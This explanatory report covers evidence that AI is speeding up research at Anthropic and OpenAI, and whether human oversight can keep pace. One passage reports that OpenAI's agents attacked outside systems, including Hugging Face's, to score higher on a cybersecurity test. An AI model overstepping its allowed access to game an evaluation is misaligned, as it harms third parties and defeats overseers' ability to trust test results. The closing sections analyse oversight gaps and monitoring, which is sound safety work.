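Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive, but it gave METR a lot of time with the two researchers who, in METR's view, know the most at the company about measuring how much AI speeds up research. Three of the models in the data were unreleased ones that Anthropic had built in the previous six months. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training ended in July, August–September and September–October, respectively.

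In exchange for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing parts include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

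Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. The second reason has some force, since METR was studying how to speed up AI research. Even the full version might not settle the matter, because much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

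### Thirteen days of progress per week

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR therefore estimates that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

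In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez illustrates those two years of progress with Anthropic's model Claude. In late 2023, Claude was a chatbot that couldn't process photos. By late 2025, Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire chat application. METR estimates that the following year brought roughly as much progress as the previous two.

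METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that readers can't see. Most staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times that rate. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement within the team.

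These figures are for overall progress. The last column of the table converts them to algorithmic progress, on the usual assumption that algorithms account for half of normal progress and that compute keeps growing as before.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Days of earlier progress per week | Weeks to make one earlier year of progress | Algorithmic progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
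| METR's judgement, low | 1.3 | 9 | 40 | 1.6 |
| AECI, low end of interval | 1.5 | 10.5 | 35 | 2 |
| AECI, central | 1.9 | 13 | 27 | 2.8 |
| METR's judgement, central | 2 | 14 | 26 | 3 |
| AECI, high end of interval | 2.8 | 20 | 19 | 4.6 |
| METR's judgement, high | 3 | 21 | 17 | 5 |

At the central AECI estimate, Anthropic makes as much overall progress each week as about 13 days would have brought at the earlier pace, and it makes a year of algorithmic progress about every 19 weeks. A year of algorithmic progress per week would be about 19 times faster.

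### What METR thinks caused the speed-up

Faster growth in training compute was the obvious alternative explanation, because models trained with more compute score higher. METR had Anthropic's compute figures and is confident that compute did not start growing faster in a way that would explain the change. Anthropic did use more compute than before, but compute growth at the old rate would only keep the index rising at the old pace.

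METR would have had to miss a roughly 90-fold increase in compute in one year for compute alone to have raised total progress to 1.9 times its old pace. This rough calculation assumes that compute normally supplies half of each year's gain and grows fivefold a year, as it has for the industry's largest training runs. Compute's contribution would then have to be 2.8 times as large, which means growth of 5^2.8 in a year.

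Other causes are harder to rule out. Rodriguez says that a hiring spree, a new store of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but none explains how long it has lasted. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. It guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the acceleration as of October 2026, perhaps about 80%. Interviews and surveys are consistent with this, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the number.

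The 80% refers to the increase in pace. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old speed, AI accounts for 0.8 of the added 1.0. Without AI, the company would move at 1.2 times its old speed, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

People still direct the work at Anthropic, where staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. According to Bot Mutiny, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

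METR's finding about compute concerns training runs, but companies also use chips to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Accounting for this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If both inputs grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and AI's share would be 55% of METR's 80%, or about 44%.

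The argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, and the company has not published how much its research compute grew. It also doesn't quite contradict METR. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither the faster researchers nor the extra chips. The distinction matters more for forecasts, because a speed-up that depends on research compute growing in step with AI's abilities will weaken if the company can't get the chips. Tadepalli therefore sees a case for regulating research compute.

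### Staff polls and the search for bottlenecks

In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into their answers, and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

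Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, it would be hard to convert into a pace of progress. If algorithms account for half of normal progress, a 12-fold researcher uplift makes overall progress about 1.6 times as fast with Davidson and Houlden's exponents, and about 2.5 times as fast with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour. Those two results span much of METR's range. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling the pace would take an uplift of roughly 40, and by that estimate the uplift in the October polls is well short of what a doubling requires.

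METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data, and it infers a significant risk that better models will speed up research further. But METR isn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis.

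The finding is also weak evidence about much higher speeds. If scarce compute limited progress to five or ten times its normal pace, a company moving at twice the normal pace could keep speeding up for another year without reaching the limit. METR published no forecasts for future models. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation and projected that Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027, and that the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that AI will take over the hardest parts of research as smoothly as it took over the easier ones.

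### Whether Mythos was a one-off jump

The acceleration first stood out in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Eight of Anthropic's leading models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, had followed a trend of about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released afterwards, scored only about one point above the trend, within the margin of error.

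The release of Opus 4.7 is only weak evidence that Mythos had not sped up Anthropic's research, because Opus 4.7 did not advance the frontier and a company can release a model that falls short of its best work. A better reason for doubt is that Mythos may have owed its scores to an unusually large training run, in which case later models might return to a slower pace of progress. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos belonged to a new tier of larger models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* also considers whether the apparent acceleration was a fluke or Anthropic catching up after a lag.

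The data available in the spring were not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Forecasting AI Futures found that the new trend was 1.86 times as steep as the old one if the break came at one point, and 4.28 times as steep if it came at another.

A single jump and a lasting change of pace would produce similar scores in April but different ones in October. If Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times the old rate of 13.6 points a year since October 2025, they would have been about 6 points above the old line in April, as Mythos Preview was, and about 12 points above it by October 2026. After a single jump, they would have stayed about 6 points above it. Even so, progress over the whole year would have been 1.4 times the usual amount, so one good model could have looked like a moderate acceleration.

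As Zvi argues, Models 2, 3 and 4 fit the lasting change. METR's evidence on training compute counts against the idea that larger training runs explain it. Outsiders who saw only the public models could not have known either.

### From "not yet" to nearly double

Anthropic published several estimates of its own in the months before METR's.

| Source in 2026 | Estimate of the speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview assessment, April | less than 2 |
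| Anthropic's risk report, August, public version | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's risk report, August, private version | just below 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, autumn | at least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card, autumn | about 1.7 |
| METR, November | 1.9 on the AECI, about 2 overall |

In the August report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that AI had doubled its pace. The company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models (Benzinga, 2026).

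METR also read the private version, which was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

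METR's complaint seems fair. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within a few per cent, so a central estimate just under 2 gives little reason to think that the true value is below 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

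The estimates in the table aren't directly comparable. In August, Anthropic compared its pace with what it would be without AI, whereas METR's 1.9 is relative to the past pace. The 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae explains, so the difference doesn't show that research sped up by a tenth between the two documents.

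### How much weight the estimate can bear

The AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers a computer or language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Much of AI research is messy in this sense. But METR also saw signs that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and that some growth rates had recently risen further. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on more and more of the index's benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

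The baseline is another weak point, because METR gives reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 20% faster, an acceleration of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6. When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

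Other choices in the analysis produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the confidence interval. With so few models to fit, a different start date or selection of models can change the slope a great deal. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the index alone doesn't establish a doubling. METR's higher confidence comes partly from the evidence it couldn't publish.

One reason to trust METR's judgement is that it did not expect this result. In a summary that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR says a clear acceleration of overall progress would be surprising. Research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so other inputs would probably have to increase remarkably to double the pace. Greenblatt had also expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

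METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. Partway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

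The study appeared while Anthropic was preparing for a public share offering planned for later in November. It isn't obvious which result would have suited Anthropic, because investors might welcome evidence that a company is pulling ahead or worry that regulators will step in. McCandlish says the company began the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. Still, Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake when it decided what the public could read. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let someone outside Anthropic and METR examine the full report.

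### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report and Anthropic's policy that the company already seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the pace of progress. METR was more cautious in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold at the time.

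METR's central estimate does not clearly satisfy the policy's wording. Anthropic requires the pace of progress to be double what it would expect without significant contributions from AI. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. For that ratio to reach 2, with AI still causing 80% of the increase, overall progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before, which is near the top of METR's range. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of the increase, a doubled pace gives a ratio of at most about 1.3.

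The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help. The average from March 2024 to October 2025 may be lower than that fastest pace, and if so, using it as the baseline would make the threshold look closer than it is.

Cotra's reading is stronger on the other conditions. METR thinks automation explains most of the speed-up, and its search for bottlenecks gives some reason to expect further acceleration. Anthropic can also cross the threshold if it expects a doubling but hasn't yet observed one. A company with a speed-up of 1.7 whose models are taking over more of its research could reasonably expect to reach 2 soon.

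When METR's report came out, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. Zinner reported that the company determined that same month that it had met the threshold on the basis of future models. This matches Cotra's view of the outcome but doesn't establish whether the pace had already doubled by the policy's definition, or had done so in July.

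*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. At 1.9 times the old pace, six weeks brings about as much progress as 11 weeks did before. The delay could also make the next AECI results flatten and then jump, regardless of the pace of research.

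## What OpenAI's figures and public records show

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's estimate, whereas OpenAI has volunteered many of its own figures. It published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September 2026 and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November. The November report sorts its figures into inputs (such as labour and compute), the process by which researchers turn those inputs into better models, and outputs (improvements in the models). The gains shrink from inputs to outputs. AI agents' working time grew elevenfold in five months, but OpenAI's models improved only about 1.2 times as fast as Epoch AI's figure for the industry.

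### Agents that work longer hours than the staff

OpenAI counts eight hours of an agent's running time as one agent-workday. Until June 2026, agents in its research organisation worked fewer hours in total than people did. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human labour. In October, each researcher ran 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). If people work five days a week, the October rate is about 8 agent-workdays per human workday.

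At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up from about $600 in mid-August. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that more than a tenth of researchers had at least 16 agents running at once. These figures don't measure what the agents achieved, since an agent that spends all night on a job that fails can add as much usage as one that finds a serious bug.

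OpenAI measured the agents' value more directly by asking 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as well as the full team without agents, researcher uplift is about 1.7 (1/0.6). The compute answer implies an uplift of about 1.4 (1/0.7) under Davidson and Houlden's equal weights for labour and compute.

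Both figures are within the range of 1.4 to 2 that technical workers gave METR for the value of AI, and far below the 12 from Anthropic's staff polls. Asking people what they would give up probably makes them think harder than asking for a multiplier, but nobody at OpenAI actually had to give anything up. Teams would also give up their least useful experiments first, so the true uplift would be lower.

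### What the agents finish without help

Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Human help makes a large difference on long tasks. In September, OpenAI reported that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

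Success also varies widely with the type of work:

| Work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

By Amdahl's law, the tasks at the bottom will take up a growing share of researchers' time as agents take over those at the top. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. These changes could make the improvement look larger than it is, because people learn which tasks suit an agent, or smaller, because they start to trust it with harder ones.

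People still supplied most of the important ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea but could not get it to work well until Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. These are recollections from a few staff, but they suggest a notable change between models released about two months apart. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

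In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. The question closely resembles OpenAI's definition of its High level for self-improvement. The success rates and the origin of the ideas don't suggest that OpenAI is near full automation, which would put it at the Critical level.

### Why the models improved only slightly faster

OpenAI keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, built from public benchmarks and internal tests. Progress on that version has run at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Epoch AI's own figure is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 1.2 times Epoch AI's, but the two indexes use different tests, and OpenAI's models score higher on the company's version than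 on the original. The ratio also can't show that AI helps OpenAI less than Anthropic, because METR's factor of 1.9 for Anthropic compares that company with its own earlier, slower progress.

The earlier growth equations would predict roughly this kind of modest gain. If we generously assume that an agent-workday is worth as much as a human one, eight of them plus the researcher's own day provide nine times as much labour. With a labour exponent of 0.3, algorithmic progress speeds up by 9^0.3, or 1.9 times. If compute grows as usual and supplies half of normal progress, overall progress speeds up by about 1.5 times. A ratio of 1.2 requires only about 2.7 times as much labour. Overall progress would be only 6–8% faster at the uplift of 1.4 to 1.7 implied by the survey.

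Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, sped up one component of the software used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. The component presumably accounted for only about 5% of that time.

OpenAI's response to new security restrictions suggests that compute is scarce there too. In August, the company confined its Astra model to higher-security research environments. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Teams increased their use of other models enough to offset about 85% of that drop, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips.

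Measures of output also lag behind the research, as a note by METR (2026) points out. The index period began in August 2025, but agents' working hours passed people's only in June 2026. If OpenAI's models gained 14 points a year for the first ten months, an average of 16.4 over all fifteen would imply about 21 points a year in the last five, or 1.5 times the old pace. The modest average is compatible with a much larger recent acceleration.

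### Perplexity and the pace of pretraining

A capabilities index combines the effects of every stage of training. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues for tracking pretraining separately. During pretraining, a model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token in a text. Log-perplexity measures how well it does this:

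- log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability assigned to the actual next token)

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI tests its models' predictions on a fixed snapshot of company code that it holds out of training. Perfect prediction scores 0, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%.

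Zvi points out that the score, where lower is better, hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It began to improve again with GPT-5.3, fell steeply through GPT-6.2, and is lower still for an unreleased model. The measure missed much of the progress made between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Figures in Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) imply that the length of programming task a model could complete half the time rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 6 hours for GPT-5.2. Most of that gain came from post-training and reasoning, and Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning does not lower log-perplexity.

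Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, so it may not mark the start of an intelligence explosion. The dates fit this explanation, since METR had measured a version of GPT-5.3 by February, months before agents at OpenAI worked as many hours as people. However, Pachocki reports meaningful design contributions from AI for the most recent models, as the pretraining researchers did for GPT-6.2 Astra.

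Pachocki thinks that many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027. The argument is an analogy with mathematics, where OpenAI's models went quickly from little success to solving one open problem after another. Deep learning also has a history of simple insights that researchers missed for years. But deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, as Pachocki concedes, and experiments need chips. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits to development based partly on perplexity.

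Comparing scores is difficult because companies divide text into tokens differently. If a model's penalties over a passage add up to 900, its log-perplexity is 0.9 when the passage is split into 1,000 tokens and 1.0 when it is split into 900 longer ones, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi mentions a concern that the published series may not correct for this. If so, the change could have hidden some progress during the flat stretch.

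Companies could avoid this problem by dividing the total penalty by the length of the text in bytes. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests this for future comparisons. For now, Microsoft has used OpenAI's tokenizer and test data to score its MAI-2 Base model at 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this, though OpenAI admits that the held-out sample is small.

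Even fully comparable scores would not give a rate of algorithmic progress, because larger training runs lower perplexity too. The same drop in score also means something different near the lowest possible score, which is unknown and depends on how unpredictable the text is. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 removes about half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.6, but only about a quarter if it is 0.3. The series is most useful for detecting when pretraining speeds up within one company, which outsiders could not otherwise see.

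### Longer tasks on benchmarks and at work

Time horizons offer a public check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model should complete half the time. METR pays experts to do most of the tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The times are for people new to a project, so a task rated at two hours might take an experienced employee much less.

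In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time of the horizon at 196 days over the whole record and 131 days for models since 2023. The previous version of the test had given 165 days for the recent period. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the estimates in November. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The current doubling rate is about 1.8 times the long-run rate.

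Most of this acceleration came before agents did much research. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, had already found that task length doubled about every 3.5 months among models from 2024 and 2025. It attributed the faster trend to companies scaling up reinforcement learning, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. By November, the trend had neither slowed nor clearly accelerated further. If research had doubled in speed and task length had responded in proportion, the doubling time would have fallen below two months.

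The measurements are too noisy to rule that out. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. On METR's older tasks, estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because the best models could already do nearly all of them. The longer tasks in the November update help, but they take more human labour to time.

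The update also included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Similarly, OpenAI's researchers still consider themselves better than AI models at choosing which ideas to pursue.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adjusts for ambiguous requests and broken tools and estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. Extrapolations from benchmarks predict the same success rate on tasks 33 times as long.

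OpenAI's published success rates make it possible to check the trend roughly. Fitting a logistic curve, the type METR uses, to the two success rates for each month gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

The 80% figures are extrapolated to well below the two-hour tasks in the data, so they are much less certain. Still, they support Naam's view that reliability on real work is improving slowly. The 50% horizon, by contrast, is growing only somewhat more slowly than on METR's tasks. Agents are becoming able to do longer jobs without becoming dependable on short ones, so researchers still have to check the results. How much an agent speeds up research therefore depends on how quickly someone can tell whether it has succeeded.

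### Counting discoveries

If AI were speeding up research, discoveries should arrive faster. In METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush use public records up to August to test whether the overall rate of discovery changed around January 2026. This method can detect AI's influence even when discoverers don't mention using AI.

The clearest change is in computer security, where people and AI systems are reporting many more vulnerabilities. The last column shows the partial 2026 count scaled up to a full year.

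| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026, up to the date shown | Yearly rate relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8× |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11× |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8× |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5× |

Discoverers credited AI for 42% of the cURL reports but only 1.3% of Microsoft's. The increase in reported vulnerabilities may partly reflect a surge in spending on finding them, including up to $100 million of AI credits that Anthropic pledged for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Reports of more severe vulnerabilities have generally accelerated less. In the first half of 2026, the number of vulnerabilities known to have been used in attacks grew by 10%, while the number newly reported grew by 45%, though attacks can come months or years after a report.

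Mathematics also seems to have sped up, but progress there is harder to count because one result can matter more than a thousand others. Monthly combinatorics submissions to a major preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. AI also helped solve three problems, one only partly, from well-known lists that predate these models. METR considered this weak evidence. The evidence is stronger now because AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem.

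The records closest to algorithmic progress show no clear acceleration. METR examined seven such records, including a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Training time in that contest fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year, close to the 2.7-fold that Ho and colleagues estimated for pretraining. AI was credited with five contributions, which account for a fairly small share of the total. The chess program Stockfish has kept improving by about 50 rating points a year, and a language model is credited in only one of its accepted changes, which made the program 0.6% faster.

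METR found this puzzling because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. Perhaps people spent far more on finding vulnerabilities than on improving public algorithms. AI may also be worse at these problems, or the contests may have too few records to show a change.

The records also exclude discoveries that companies keep secret. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped make its models generate text over 15% more efficiently, a gain that would not appear in the records of any public contest. Anthropic has limited how much Claude Fable 5 helps with frontier AI development, including pretraining and training across many chips. Outsiders who use the public model therefore can't reproduce the conditions in which a company's own research might be accelerating.

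## Whether human oversight can keep up

People oversee AI research by testing new models, monitoring their behavior and deciding whether to continue. Evaluators need weeks to run tests and interpret the results, engineers need days to find out why a model misbehaved, and executives or regulators need time to agree on a response. Faster research doesn't automatically shorten any of these jobs. At a higher progress multiplier, models change more during each review, and the findings may describe a system the company has already replaced.

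The feedback loop adds to the problem because each new model soon starts helping to build the next one. Rodriguez explains that each round leaves less time to verify that a model is safe before it starts this work. If reviewers miss a flaw, the model may help design its successor with that flaw still in place.

### How much changes during one review

METR's assessment of Anthropic lasted 11 weeks. Multiplying 11 weeks by the multiplier gives the number of weeks of progress, at the earlier pace, that would happen during a review of that length. Dividing 11 weeks by the multiplier gives how short a review would have to be for only 11 weeks of progress at the earlier pace to happen during it.

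| Multiplier | Earlier progress during an 11-week review | Length of a review that spans 11 weeks of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 2 | 5 months | 5.5 weeks |
| 10 | 2 years | 8 days |
| 52 | 11 years | 1.5 days |

At a multiplier of 2, roughly METR's estimate for overall progress at Anthropic, reviewers can still keep up with some effort. For example, METR's data includes two unreleased models that finished training during its study. At a multiplier of 10, AI advances as much during one review as Claude did between late 2023 and late 2025. At 52, it advances as much as it did between 2015, two years before the transformer, and 2026.

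These comparisons apply the multiplier to overall progress. If only algorithmic progress speeds up and compute grows as usual, the same 11 weeks contain about 4 months, 14 months and 5.6 years of overall progress.

The calculation also assumes that research continues during the review. A company can stop instead, as OpenAI partly did in July 2026. To score higher on a cybersecurity test, its agents had attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. But a company that stops loses more progress when research is faster. At a multiplier of 52, a two-week halt would lose two years of progress relative to a competitor that carried on.

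### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. People have oversight to the extent that they understand the research process and exercise informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-written code for errors. A company with the capacity for oversight, such as plenty of reviewers and monitoring tools, may still skip checks to save time or money.

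Automation could narrow the gap between AI progress and human oversight. It frees researchers from routine work, giving them time they could spend on oversight. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor the agents continuously, which would be unacceptable for human staff. Better models may also make fewer mistakes than people.

Automating AI research could also make oversight harder. Agents produce more code and experiments to check, and their results may be harder to understand. Researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. If a company employs far fewer researchers, a handful of people may make the most dangerous decisions with few checks on them. Each decision also matters more when the next model brings a larger jump in ability.

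Anthropic's typical engineer merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If each line needs as much scrutiny as before and people spend the same hours on review, AI has to do seven eighths of the reviewing. If the volume of work grew in proportion to the pace of progress, AI would have to do 90% of the reviewing at a multiplier of 10 and 98% at 52. People would then depend almost entirely on AI reviewers, whose reliability they would also have to check.

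Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects. Those most relevant to oversight differ in how hard they are to collect:

| Metric | What it would help to show | Effort for a company |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still make the important choices | Lower |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether the time that AI saves goes into oversight | Lower |
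| Lists of AI permissions | What agents may do on a company's systems | Lower |
| AI subversion incidents | How often AI systems act against those overseeing them | Medium |
| Retrospectives on oversight | How many errors got past reviewers | Highest |

No single metric is enough, but some combinations would be worrying, such as AI making more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also rise. Retrospectives measure the gap most directly, but they take the most effort and cover only past work. If a company needs three months to learn which errors its reviewers missed, its findings are half a year of progress out of date at a multiplier of 2, and 13 years out of date at 52.

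### Why experts could not agree on the speed

Overseers could prepare better if they knew how fast research would become. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss this. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, and the other expecting slower progress that would level off much earlier.

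More data may not settle the disagreement, because the two groups make different assumptions about how AI research works. If agents' success rate on coding tasks rises from 50% to 90%, someone who thinks coding is most of the work will expect research to accelerate sharply. But someone who thinks progress depends on choosing the right experiments will expect that choice to become the bottleneck, and see the same figure as evidence that the easy gains are nearly over.

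A similar dispute followed in late 2026. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that a naive extrapolation from METR's Anthropic study puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's records of real work to argue that forecasts of agents' abilities are becoming less accurate. Both could be right about what they measured, since benchmarks and office work are different kinds of evidence.

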